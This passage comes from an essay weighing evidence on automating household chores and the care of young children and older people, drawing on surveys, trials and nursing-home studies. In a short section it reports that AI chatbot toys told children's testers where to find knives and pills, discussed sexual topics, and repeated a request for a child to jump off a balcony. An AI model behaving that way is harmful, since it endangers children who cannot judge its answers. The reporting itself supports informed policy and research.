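Hertog and colleagues estimated that automation could save 50–60% of unpaid work in Britain and Japan, considerably more than the expert panel expected. They matched each household task to similar paid jobs, took published percentage scores for how easily machines could do those jobs, and reduced the time spent on the task by that percentage. By this method, British women aged 20 to 59 who do unpaid work would save about three hours on a weekday, and Japanese women up to three and a half.

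Hertog and colleagues use three sets of scores to estimate how much time machines could save, but two of the sets give the probability that machines will take over a whole job, not a share of working time. The best-known set comes from Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who predicted in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Their score for cleaners is 66%. For a family that spends 100 minutes on cleaning, this means a 66% chance that a machine could do all of it, but Hertog and colleagues count it as a saving of 66 minutes.

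They acknowledge the problem and argue that the two measures give about the same result over many tasks, just as the share of heads settles near half over many coin tosses. But the tasks are less independent than coin tosses. A robot with good hands and good judgment could probably cook, clean and fold laundry, and without such a robot people will have to go on doing all three. The actual saving could therefore be much larger or much smaller than 60%.

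The estimate may be too low because the probabilities also leave out the time a family could save with a machine that only partly replaces a cleaner. But a hotel laundry can afford equipment that wouldn't be worth buying for a flat, so Hertog and colleagues regard their figures as a likely upper limit.

Some of the matches between household tasks and jobs are also strange. Taking a child somewhere scores 78% because the researchers matched it with taxi drivers, cleaners and maids, while the expert panel put it at 24% in ten years. The three sets of scores are 52%, 6% and 54% for adult care, and 8%, less than 1% and 56% for looking after a child. These differences largely cancel out in the total, so there is little reason to trust the scores for care just because all three sets give 50–60% overall.

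### Which tasks people would hand over

The same British and Japanese project surveyed 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in Britain about the 17 tasks. Respondents said whether they would consider using the technology at home if it existed. Those who said yes then saw the lowest price the experts had predicted and answered again.

*AI will transform approximately 40% of household work to automation* (2024), a summary by JST, the Japanese agency that helped fund the project, reports that overall willingness to use machines for housework and care was high. Younger people were more willing than older people, especially in Britain. British women were less willing than British men to use machines for childcare, while Japanese women were particularly willing to use them to care for adults. Women do more of both kinds of care, so willingness doesn't simply rise with the amount of work people do.

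In a separate experiment, people imagined different wages, working hours and prices, and chose whether to do a task themselves, leave it to their spouse, use a robot or hire someone. They most often chose to do it themselves, followed by leaving it to their spouse, using a robot and hiring someone. *AIと無償労働の未来* (Nagase and Hertog, 2023) reports that people in both countries were more willing to use robots for housework than for care.

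*AI 等テクノロジーと世帯における無償労働の未来* (Nagase, 2023), the project's final report, describes how Japanese women's choices changed when their hypothetical wage rose. They clearly turned to robots more for cooking and cleaning, but tended to ask their husbands to help with childcare and to hire a human helper to care for an older person. Higher wages may therefore increase demand for robots to do housework and for other people to provide care.

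The project then multiplied the experts' ten-year forecasts by the share of people who would use each technology. In a simulation for 2060, machines did 14.2% of unpaid work in Japan and 12.7% in Britain, about a third of the 39% that the experts thought possible. In Japan the figure was 15.5% for housework, 14.3% for the care of adults and only 4.9% for childcare. The simulation assumes that the technology and people's attitudes will stay as the surveys described them, so these figures are not really predictions for 2060, but they do show how much the use of machines depends on whether people want them.

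Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026), in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, tried to measure how strongly people dislike the idea of a robot doing the work. In March 2022 they surveyed 4,951 married people in Japan about a cooking robot, giving each person three imaginary situations. In their model, people compare the options by effective price:

effective price = price × (1 − δ) ÷ hours of own work saved

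δ measures how much someone likes or dislikes a way of getting the work done, apart from the meal it produces. Suppose a robot costs $10 an hour and each hour saves one hour of cooking. Someone with no feelings about robots has a δ of zero and treats the price as $10. Someone with a δ of −1 treats it as $20, and won't use the robot if an hour of their own time is worth $15. A subsidy of two thirds would cut that person's effective price to about $7, so they would use it. But for someone with a δ of −10, the effective price would still be about $37 after the subsidy.

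In the experiment, people were only about 15 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when it was the cheapest option, so cost was not all that mattered to them. Omori and colleagues estimate that 22–29% of people would use a cooking robot without a subsidy and that a two-thirds subsidy would persuade only another 2%.

This is a serious problem for the idea that people will adopt robots without encouragement once they are cheap, at least in Japan. Cooking should be one of the easier tasks to hand to a robot, since it doesn't involve touching or comforting anyone. But the people in the survey were judging a machine they had never seen, and they may have doubted that it would be safe or cook well. Attitudes could change quickly once a neighbor has a robot that works. The survey also asked husbands and wives separately, although couples would usually decide together.

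### Privacy and liability

A machine that works in a home has to collect information about it. Hertog and Hollis point out that a cleaning robot's data could reveal how many people live there and what their routines are. The Wuhan company plans to collect data while its robots work, with the users' informed consent, and says it will use the data only for product research. But an adult who consents can't easily do so for a visitor or a grandfather with dementia. Hertog and colleagues also cite evidence that abusive partners have used smart home devices to terrorize their victims.

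A digital assistant needs personal information to be useful, so families can't avoid the risk of a leak just by sharing less. When OpenAI's researchers withheld the extra personal context from the *LifeVal* tasks, performance fell substantially. An assistant can do far more for a grandfather if it knows about his prescriptions, bank account and bad nights, but a leak would then do him more harm.

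Liability matters most for hands-on care. The maker could offer a refund for a broken plate. But if a robot drops someone it is lifting, the cause could be a worn joint, a faulty software update or a rug that somebody moved, and the maker, the software company and the family might each blame the others. Insurers may refuse to cover robots that lift people until it is clear who would pay, even if the robots are reliable enough.

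## Human contact in the care of children

Experts who doubted that machines would take over childcare often worried less about what the machines could do than about what they would do to the child. A robot that could safely dress, feed and watch a two-year-old might still be bad for her if children need something from people that machines can't give. That objection can mean at least three different things:

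- Children need responsive interaction, in which someone or something reacts to what they do and say.
- They need that interaction to come from a human being.
- They need it to come from particular people who stay in their lives.

If children need only responsive care, a good enough machine could in principle do much of the work of raising them. If that care has to come from a human being, a machine would not be enough, but a series of kind nannies could be. If it has to come from people who stay in the child's life, a series of nannies would not be enough either. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

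### Children moved from institutions to foster families

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides the strongest evidence that care can keep small children alive and still harm them. In 2001, researchers began recruiting 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions in Romania's capital. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, one of the project's later papers, describes how the team drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families and which would stay. The team had found and trained the foster families itself, and it also followed 72 children of similar ages who had never lived in an institution.

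Drawing names matters because foster parents might otherwise have picked the healthiest or most cheerful children, who would have done better anyway. With random assignment, later differences between the groups most likely come from the care they received.

By age four and a half, the foster children's scores on cognitive tests had improved but were still well below those of children who had never been in an institution, according to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* They recovered more than the children who stayed in institutions, and the review *Early stress exposure* adds that moving early may have been especially important. Some benefits lasted to age 16, when the foster care group was less irritable than the other group, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

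The trial may understate how much the institutions harmed children. The researchers didn't stop children in the comparison group from leaving, and many later moved to families. By about age 12, children in the two groups had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

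*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the institutions had about 12 children for each caregiver. If a caregiver divided twelve waking hours equally, each child would get one hour of her attention a day, including feeding and washing. Children in institutions also typically have no adult who is mainly theirs. Foster care gave children both more response from adults and a lasting relationship, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show that children need people rather than machines, because people cared for the children in both settings.

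The claim that children need particular people comes mainly from attachment theory, which the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed. An attachment is a small child's bond with a caregiver, whom the child seeks out when frightened or hurt. *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship* cites research that found disorganized attachment in 60% of children in institutions, compared with 15–24% of other children. A child with this pattern has no consistent way of seeking comfort, and may approach a caregiver and then freeze or turn away.

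These figures fit the idea that children need someone who stays, but they have the same weakness as the trial, since children in institutions lack attention of every kind. Attachment theory also doesn't require one person to provide all the care. The two-year-old in the imaginary household has two parents, a grandfather and nursery staff, and nobody would expect her to suffer because her father bathes her on some nights and her mother on others. A machine that took over a few hours of her care would be a much smaller change than the Bucharest children experienced.

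### Live speakers, recordings and video calls

Young babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at telling foreign ones apart. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether about five hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American babies. Over four weeks, nine-month-olds came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. The speakers looked the babies in the eye and used their names. A second group had the same kind of sessions in English.

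The researchers then played one Mandarin consonant over and over and sometimes switched to a similar one. A baby who turned her head at the switch saw a toy bear bang a drum. The babies who had heard Mandarin were right 65.7% of the time and the others 56.7%. Guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies raised in Taiwan.

In a second experiment, other babies heard Mandarin in recordings of the same four speakers, either on video or as sound alone. They heard about 50% more syllables than the babies in the live sessions, but did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

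Kuhl and colleagues didn't test a responsive machine, so their results can't show that one would fail to teach babies these sounds. A University of Washington press release quoted Kuhl as saying that babies can learn them "only if the language is produced by a human", but the recordings were of human speech too. Unlike a live speaker, the woman on the screen couldn't follow a baby's gaze to the toy train or say the baby's name when the baby looked away. On a five-point scale of attention, babies averaged 3.5 with a live speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with sound alone. A responsive machine could do some of what the live speaker did to hold their attention.

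The experiment doesn't support the claim that children need particular people, at least for learning sounds, because the babies learned from four near-strangers who took turns speaking. It was also small, with only 10 babies finishing the live Mandarin sessions. Babies do learn some things from a screen. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* cites evidence that babies of 8 to 10 months who watched daily videos learned to tell apart faces of another race.

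Sarah Roseberry and colleagues separated responsiveness from physical presence in a 2014 study of 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. They taught the toddlers four made-up verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, some toddlers met the experimenter in person, some talked to her on a video call, and some watched a recording of her call with another child. In the recording she was just as lively, but her questions and pauses suited the other child. The researchers then showed each toddler two film clips side by side, asked where the "meeping" was, and recorded where the child looked or pointed.

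The toddlers learned the verbs in person and on the video call, but not from the recording. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* reports the team's interpretation that children learn from a timely and meaningful response "even when that response comes from a screen".

Another experiment, *Let's Chat*, varied whether toddlers saw the speaker in person or on video, and whether she responded to them. It found that a responsive speaker on video wasn't enough for toddlers to learn a new word, so responsiveness may help only under some conditions. In both experiments the responses came from a person, so neither is evidence about what a toddler would learn from a machine.

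### Story reading with a conversational AI

Smart speakers let researchers test a machine that responds. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues (2022) studied 117 children aged three to six at five American childcare centers. Each child looked at a picture book about three bears who break their mother's blue seashell, while either an adult or a Google smart speaker read it aloud. For about half the children, the reader stopped nine times to ask a question, such as what the bears had broken, and replied to the answer. The rest heard the story without questions.

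Children who were asked questions understood the story better, by 0.51 standard deviations. It made no statistically significant difference whether the questions and the story came from the adult or the machine.

On average, children understood slightly less with the machine, by 0.14 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies that the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.38 lower to 0.10 higher, so the result doesn't show that the machine and the adult were equally good. The adult also had to follow the machine's script. If a child wanted to talk about her own trip to the beach, the adult gave a brief reply and went on reading. Using the same script is a good way to test whether the same words work equally well from a machine, but it kept the adult from doing much of what an adult can do better.

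*Same benefits, different communication patterns* (2020), which reports a similar experiment with 90 children, found that a smart speaker's questions helped comprehension as much as an adult's, but that children talked differently to the speaker in several ways. Xu argues in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024) that children's development benefits most from the parts of a conversation they lead, and that AI is still poor at encouraging them to lead. In her studies, children as young as four recognized that AI isn't human and sensed that it can't really empathize with them. If children hold back because they know this, making AI better at conversation may not change that.

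Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* gives a related reason for doubt. Chatbots learn language from large amounts of text, while children learn it from people who use it, so a sentence may teach a child less when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person. The smart-speaker trials are some evidence against this, though they measured only whether children understood one story.

Xu and colleagues ran their experiment in 2019, when a smart speaker could do little more than follow a script, whereas large language models can follow a child's digressions. *Parent led vs AI guided dialogic reading* randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with such a model or with a parent. The children who read with the AI understood the story better than those who read with a parent and did about as well on vocabulary and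 retelling, both immediately and later. But the designers had built the AI to ask questions and give hints, while the parents read in their usual way, perhaps in a language they didn't speak well.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested a chatbot in Beijing with 148 children from poorer families (*Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*). The children who benefited were those who already had stronger language skills. This is discouraging because one of the main hopes for such chatbots is that they will help children who are behind.

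The four main studies varied different things:

| Comparison | Responsiveness | Person or machine | Lasting relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucharest: foster family or institution | Differed | People in both | Differed |
| Kuhl: live speaker or recording | Differed | Live or recorded person | None in either |
| Roseberry: video call or recording | Differed | Person on screen in both | None in either |
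| Xu: smart speaker or adult, same script | About the same | Differed | None in either |

Only the story-reading trials compare a responsive machine with a responsive person. They suggest that a human reader isn't essential for a child to remember details of a story. But a 15-minute session can't show whom she would run to after a fall, how she would learn to share a toy, or what she would be like at sixteen if a machine had read her every story.

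### Small classes, tutors and AI tutors

Children seem to gain from more adult attention than they usually get. In the late 1980s, the Tennessee STAR experiment randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes that averaged about 15 or 22 children. Those in the smaller classes learned more. They were also 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, against a baseline of 26.4%. Cutting classes from 22 to 15 takes nearly 50% more teachers, so the gain is expensive, but it lasted well over a decade.

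Tutoring gives a child far more attention than a small class does. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 89 randomized trials, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found that tutoring raised achievement by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. It worked best when teachers or teaching assistants tutored at least three days a week during the school day.

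These studies support the claim that children need responsive interaction, but all the tutors and teachers were human, so the studies can't show whether the interaction has to come from a person. A tutor notices that a boy has misunderstood fractions and explains them again, which a machine can clearly do too. She also remembers his football match and would be disappointed if he missed a lesson. Pupils who get on well with their teachers tend to achieve more and feel happier at school, but pupils who are already doing well may be easier to get on with.

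Trials of AI tutors have mostly involved teenagers, and the results depend heavily on how the tutor works. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. A version that gave hints rather than answers avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

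AI has looked more promising when it works with a human tutor. In a 2025 trial by Google DeepMind and the British company Eedi, 165 secondary-school students got help with mathematics by text message. Human tutors checked the AI's messages and sent about three-quarters of them with almost no changes. Students who had this help solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, while students who had a human tutor alone solved 61%. In an earlier trial at Stanford, an AI called Tutor CoPilot gave 900 tutors suggestions for what to say next. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the students of the lowest-rated tutors were 9 points more likely.

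The models in these trials were weaker than today's, so current AI tutors may do better. But a fifteen-year-old practicing algebra already has parents, friends and some idea of why she is doing it, so an AI tutor's success with her is no reason to think the same software could look after a two-year-old.

### AI toys

Companies already sell soft toys, dolls and small robots that use AI to hold conversations with young children. Some have told testers how to light matches and where to find knives and pills, and have discussed sexually explicit topics, according to Wiener's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two toys after tests by the consumer group PIRG, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

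*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers in Britain gave sexualized answers to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in the country with no evidence of safety testing. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that later the same month, another toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, and 52 MPs and members of the House of Lords called for AI toys to be withdrawn from sale until they are proven safe.

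Testers often try to provoke a failure, so their results don't measure how often a child at play would hear such things. But a toddler can't judge whether an answer is dangerous, and if thousands of children talk to a toy every day, they will ask it many odd questions.

In September 2026, California banned the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. The ban runs until January 1, 2031 (Kantra, 2026, *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16*). An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics among the ban's supporters and the retailers' association among its opponents. In November, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys that starts at the end of February 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Cluley, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot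 toys*).

A federal bill would go further and cover "childcare articles" as well as toys, according to *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), from the congressman's office. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the bill might cover some machines that could relieve parents, such as a talking baby monitor.

Better software could probably stop most toys from telling children where the knives are. Emotional attachment is a harder problem, because a toy that listens and responds well is more likely to become important to a child. Washington State's legislature has passed a bill that restricts chatbots from fostering emotional attachment or encouraging users to withdraw from their families, according to the Toy Association's *AI in Toys*. Wiener cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers found talking with an AI companion at least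 as satisfying as talking with friends. We don't know whether younger children feel the same way, or whether it harms them.

Children have long loved stuffed animals, usually without harm, but a toy that can answer them competes more with the people around them. A machine might be a more constant presence than a nanny, who can resign or go on vacation, but that depends on the company that runs it. The company could go bankrupt, raise the subscription price, or release an update that suddenly changes the toy's personality. If children need lasting relationships, losing a much-loved machine could hurt a child more than never having had one.

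### Why nobody has tested long-term machine care

A direct test would randomly assign babies to grow up mainly with machines or mainly with people, and follow them for sixteen years as the Bucharest team did. No ethics committee would approve it. The Bucharest trial was defensible because the children were already in institutions, and the researchers moved some of them to care they expected to be better. A trial of machine care would move children from care that usually works to care that nobody has tried. Steve Padilla, the state senator who proposed California's ban, made a similar point about toys, saying that children "cannot be used as lab rats", according to Gizmodo's *California Could Get a 4-Year Ban on Toys With AI Chatbots*.

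In the closest experiments, from the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant rhesus monkeys with dummy mothers made of wire or cloth. The infants clung to the cloth dummies for comfort, but many monkeys raised without real companions grew up unable to mate or look after their own young normally. The dummies didn't respond to the infants, so these cruel experiments don't show what would happen with a responsive machine.

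Researchers could instead start with a few minutes of machine care while a parent is in the room and check for harm before trying longer periods. This would catch obvious problems, such as a child's distress, but could miss harm that takes years to appear. They could also study families who choose to rely heavily on machines. Those families would probably differ from others in income, working hours and parental exhaustion, any of which could affect the children.

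Banning AI toys makes it harder to study their long-term effects on children. One version of New York's bill would have set up a committee after four years to assess these effects. If the ban worked, few children in the state would have used the toys by then, so the committee would need evidence from elsewhere.

It might be ethical to test machines where children now get very little attention. In an institution with 12 children for each caregiver, a machine that talked and read to them could hardly be worse than silence, as long as it didn't replace any staff. But the same money might instead pay for foster care, which we know helps.

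A very good machine might raise a child well, and none of this rules that out. But the evidence covers only sessions of minutes or weeks, almost all with children who had people at home.

### Machines for the work around the child

The lack of long-term evidence is a good reason to use machines for housework before childcare. A robot that does laundry and dishes might save a parent the same hour a day as one that looks after the child. If the robot is worse than it seemed, a family using it for laundry may lose some clothes, but parents using it for childcare may not find out for ten years, too late to redo that part of the child's upbringing. The childcare robot would have to offer much more than the same hour to be worth that risk.

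Using machines for chores also lets parents keep the parts of childcare they enjoy. Parents' time with children rose while their housework fell, so if machines save them an hour, they may well spend some of it with their children.

AI can also help adults care for children themselves. *Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent* (Leech, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI designed to improve how parents read with their children, for example by encouraging talk that goes beyond what is on the page. As with Tutor CoPilot, the child still deals with a person. However, the AI saves the parent no time and might even take more.

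The case for keeping machines away from direct care is weakest when the alternative is no care. When a child's parents are at work or too tired to read, her only options may be a story from a machine or no story. The trials suggest she would learn something from the machine, and 15 minutes with it is unlikely to hurt her. The danger is that her parents might come to rely on it on evenings when they would otherwise have read to her.

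Chores are also only part of what wears parents out. When a two-year-old wakes at three in the morning, a robot could change the sheets and warm some milk, but one of her parents would still be awake settling her.

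## Human contact in the care of older people

Unlike the two-year-old, her grandfather can say whether he would mind being looked after by a machine. He has fallen twice this year, so he needs somebody to notice if he falls again or becomes ill. He needs physical help, such as with getting in and out of the bath. He also wants company and to keep doing what he still can for himself.

Meeting one of these needs can make it harder to meet another. Tying a frail man into his chair may stop him from falling, but he loses his independence and eventually the strength to walk. A machine that lifts him protects his carer's back from strain, but if the carer leaves the room while it works, he has no one to talk to.

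### Who older people want help from

Some older people would rather have a machine than a stranger help them wash and use the toilet. A man who has only ever undressed in front of his wife may find a robot less embarrassing than a new aide every few weeks. He might like a device that lets him manage alone even more. Some Japanese nursing homes already have robots that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet more independently, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford University's Shorenstein APARC.

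Other people want machines kept out of care. In the large British and Japanese surveys about unpaid work, people were more willing to use robots for housework than for care. But those surveys covered adults of all ages, who may feel differently once they need help themselves.

Satake (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, asked 25 older people about a robot that could hold a conversation. Seventeen lived at home in London, and eight were outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, they liked the idea of company but complained of slow replies and shallow conversation, and worried about privacy and about the robot replacing human contact. The sample is too small to show how common these worries are.

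A larger study in Singapore looked at what makes older people willing to use a chatbot for company. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, which speaks in short, colloquial sentences and appears on screen as a cartoon of a friendly Singaporean woman. Practical matters, such as how easy they found the technology and how healthy they were, explained 26% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Three measures of how they related to the chatbot explained another 27%.

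People were more willing to use the chatbot Ami Chat if it seemed sincere and if talking to it felt like talking to a friend. But among people who felt equally close to it, those who found it more human-like were less willing to use it. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) interprets this as a preference for honest machines. That is reasonable, but everyone tried the same chatbot, so the study can't show that a less human version would have been more popular. It also measured how willing people said they were to use the chatbot after a short trial, not whether they were still using it months later.

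### Nurses and deaths in Danish nursing homes

Some of the best evidence on whether human staff keep old people alive comes from a Danish parental leave policy. In 1994, the government began offering parents up to a year's leave for each child aged eight or under. Many nurses took it, and employers couldn't hire enough replacements because nurses need a license and their pay was regulated. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017) estimates that the number of working nurses fell by 12% and stayed down.

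Some counties lost more nurses than others because more of their nurses had young children. Friedrich and Hackmann compared how death rates changed in counties that lost many nurses and counties that lost few. The ages of the nurses' children should be connected to the health of people in their late eighties only through the loss of nurses, so if deaths rose more where more nurses left, the shortage is the likely cause.

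In the program's first three years, deaths among nursing-home residents aged 85 and over rose by 13%. The program removed 1,200 nurses and led to about 1,700 more deaths a year. That is 1.4 deaths a year for each missing nurse, an effect so large that the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Hospital deaths didn't rise, but more patients were readmitted within 30 days. The published version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), estimates that hospitals lost 15% of their nurses and nursing homes 10%, and again finds a large increase in deaths only in nursing homes.

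The difference probably comes from what nurses do in each place. Danish hospitals had about three nurses for every doctor, while nursing homes had about 300. A nursing-home nurse is therefore often the only person with the training to see that a resident needs hospital care. After the nurses left, the sickest residents went to the hospital less often, and more of them died of heart, circulatory and lung diseases that a hospital could have treated.

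These results are strong evidence that staffing can affect whether people live or die, but they don't show that human contact itself keeps people alive. Nursing homes replaced the nursing assistants who went on leave, and assistants usually do much of the washing, dressing and feeding. The homes mainly lost skilled observation and judgment, some of which machines could perhaps supply by tracking a resident's pulse and breathing.

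But observation is hard to separate from contact. Hundt (2024) notes in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that care workers often sense small changes in a resident's behaviour, which can be early warnings of a health crisis. A nurse who talks to the grandfather every morning may notice that he has stopped making his usual joke. Robots may help to keep him alive if they free her to spend more time with him. But the Danish figures suggest that some residents could die if a nursing home buys robots and employs fewer nurses.

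### Robots that help staff in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the most experience with robots in nursing homes. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed Japanese homes in 2020 and 2022 about their robots, their staff and the quality of their care. The robots fall into three groups:

- Monitoring robots alert staff when, for example, a resident gets out of bed, and help residents communicate with staff and family.
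- Transfer robots help staff lift and reposition residents.
- Mobility robots help residents to move about and do daily activities themselves.

Care homes that added robots tended to add staff too. A 10% increase in robots was associated with a 0.24% increase in total employment, according to a summary of the research from the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Homes that added robots also had fewer workers quit, used restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure sores, which people get from lying or sitting too long in one position.

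A bed sensor could plausibly have these effects. Staff who get an alert when a resident stands up have less reason to tie him down. If they no longer need to look into every room every hour, they also have more time to turn the people who can't turn themselves. Lee's explanation, in an article from the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, is that robots let care workers shift to tasks involving "human touch, empathy and dexterity".

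Mobility robots were associated with more falls. This may be because the robots are dangerous, or because residents who used to sit all day were now walking. Some older people would accept a higher risk of falling to be able to get to the window by themselves, though their families might not.

A well-run home might both buy robots and keep its staff, without one causing the other. In a study published in August 2026, Eggleston, Iizuka, Lee and Ellie Xi tried to rule this out with 2017 data from about 860 homes. Japan's prefectures introduced subsidies for care robots at different times and in different amounts, so some homes had a much stronger reason to buy robots than similar homes elsewhere. Shorenstein APARC reports that, based on these differences, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. All the growth was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time.

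Those effects are very large, and the method works only if the subsidies changed staffing through robots alone. A prefecture that subsidized robots might also have helped its nursing homes recruit. The extra part-time workers could also have come from other nursing homes, which would then have lost staff.

### Robots that made work for staff

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (Wright, 2023). He spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura, watching how staff worked before, during and after the arrival of three robots. Hug lifted people, Paro was a furry seal that responded to touch and sound, and Pepper was a humanoid that entertained residents.

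The staff rejected Hug, the lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two, although they had reason to welcome it. Marshall (2023), in a *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*, reports that 86% of the staff complained of back pain, and that a resident who needed lifting needed it eight times a day. But staff had to fetch the robot before every lift, it was too big for some rooms and corridors, and it didn't suit every body. Lifting had also been a time for jokes and gossip. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright recalls that staff wanted to care with their own hands, and that one said Hug moved people "like a piece of luggage".

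All three robots needed someone to clean, store, update and move them. This took time that workers would otherwise have spent with residents, and the home eventually stopped using the robots. The staff were open to other technology, though. They kept their notes on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners to do a job nobody wanted. Across Japan, according to Marshall, only about 10% of care institutions had introduced care robots, and fewer than half of the care staff at those institutions found them useful.

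The surveys and the fieldwork can both be right, partly because they cover different machines. Much of the benefit reported in the surveys comes from monitoring robots, such as bed sensors, which stay in place and need attention only when they go off. Wright observed a lifting robot and two social robots, which staff had to fetch and supervise. The difference in machines can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also found that homes with more transfer robots looked after more residents and earned more.

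Surveys of this kind also mostly reflect homes where robots worked well enough to keep. A home that tried three robots and sent them back would appear in a later survey as a home without robots. Wright, however, studied one home, where the robots may have been an unusually bad fit, and did his fieldwork between 2016 and 2020, with machines that are now old.

It seems likely that some robots saved work and others created it. The rise in employment is what we might expect if Wright is correct, because robots that need looking after create work for more people. But if the robots had only created work, staff would probably have quit more often and residents would not have had fewer pressure sores.

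Neither result tells us much about the grandfather's own home, where nobody is on duty at night to answer an alarm.

### A robot seal and a plush toy

Paro has had a much better trial than most care robots. In 2017, the nursing researcher Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a study of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. It was a cluster trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned whole homes to Paro, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. They didn't assign residents individually, so nobody with the switched-off seal would see a neighbor using the robot. Sessions lasted 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks.

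Moyle and colleagues analysed videos of the residents and found that Paro gave them more pleasure and made them less agitated than usual care did. But Paro did better than the plush toy only at holding their attention, as residents with the working robot looked at it more and talked more. The three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of Paro's benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, and a family could buy a plush toy for a tiny fraction of the robot's price.

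*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a later paper from the trial, reports that residents with Paro had a greater reduction in the number of steps they took by day and at night. This could be good if it means less restless pacing, but not if it means less exercise. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week study in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The robot may therefore be least helpful for the residents whom staff find hardest to calm.

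### Touch by people and by objects

Helping someone wash or stand up involves touching them, and touch has effects of its own. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*, combined 137 studies that compared people who received some kind of touch with people who didn't. Most of the adult studies used massage. Some studies used an object or a robot in place of a person.

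| Average benefit of touch, in standard deviations | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Touch by a person | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Touch by an object or robot | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The effect of touch on physical outcomes such as pain and blood pressure did not clearly depend on who or what did the touching. For mental outcomes such as anxiety and depression, objects and robots helped, but only a little more than half as much as people did. Skin-to-skin contact may be part of the reason, since human touch seemed to have larger mental benefits with it than without it, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

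Adults also benefited about as much from the touch of a relative or friend as from that of a health professional (0.51 against 0.50), whereas newborn babies benefited more from a parent's touch than from a stranger's. These results don't support the idea that adults, like small children, need care from particular people. But a massage is pleasant and the person has agreed to it, so a man who enjoys one from a professional may still hate being washed by her.

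This evidence has several weaknesses. Only about 14 of the 85 studies of adults and older children involved objects or robots, and those studies may have differed from the others in many ways besides who or what did the touching. People also know whether someone is touching them, so researchers can't give anyone a placebo. Small studies tended to report bigger benefits, which suggests that some with disappointing results were never published.

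### Trials of AI companions

Companies make striking claims about how much their products reduce loneliness. ElliQ, a talking companion robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations with its owner, suggests activities and remembers what it hears. *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeats a claim that New York State found a "95% reduction in loneliness" among people who used it for at least 30 days. The figure may mean that 95% of users said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%. It leaves out anyone who gave up within a month, and there was no comparison group. Elizabeth Broadbent, a researcher, told The Robot Report that a large majority of those who replied to a survey of ElliQ's users felt less lonely, and that the next step should be a randomized trial.

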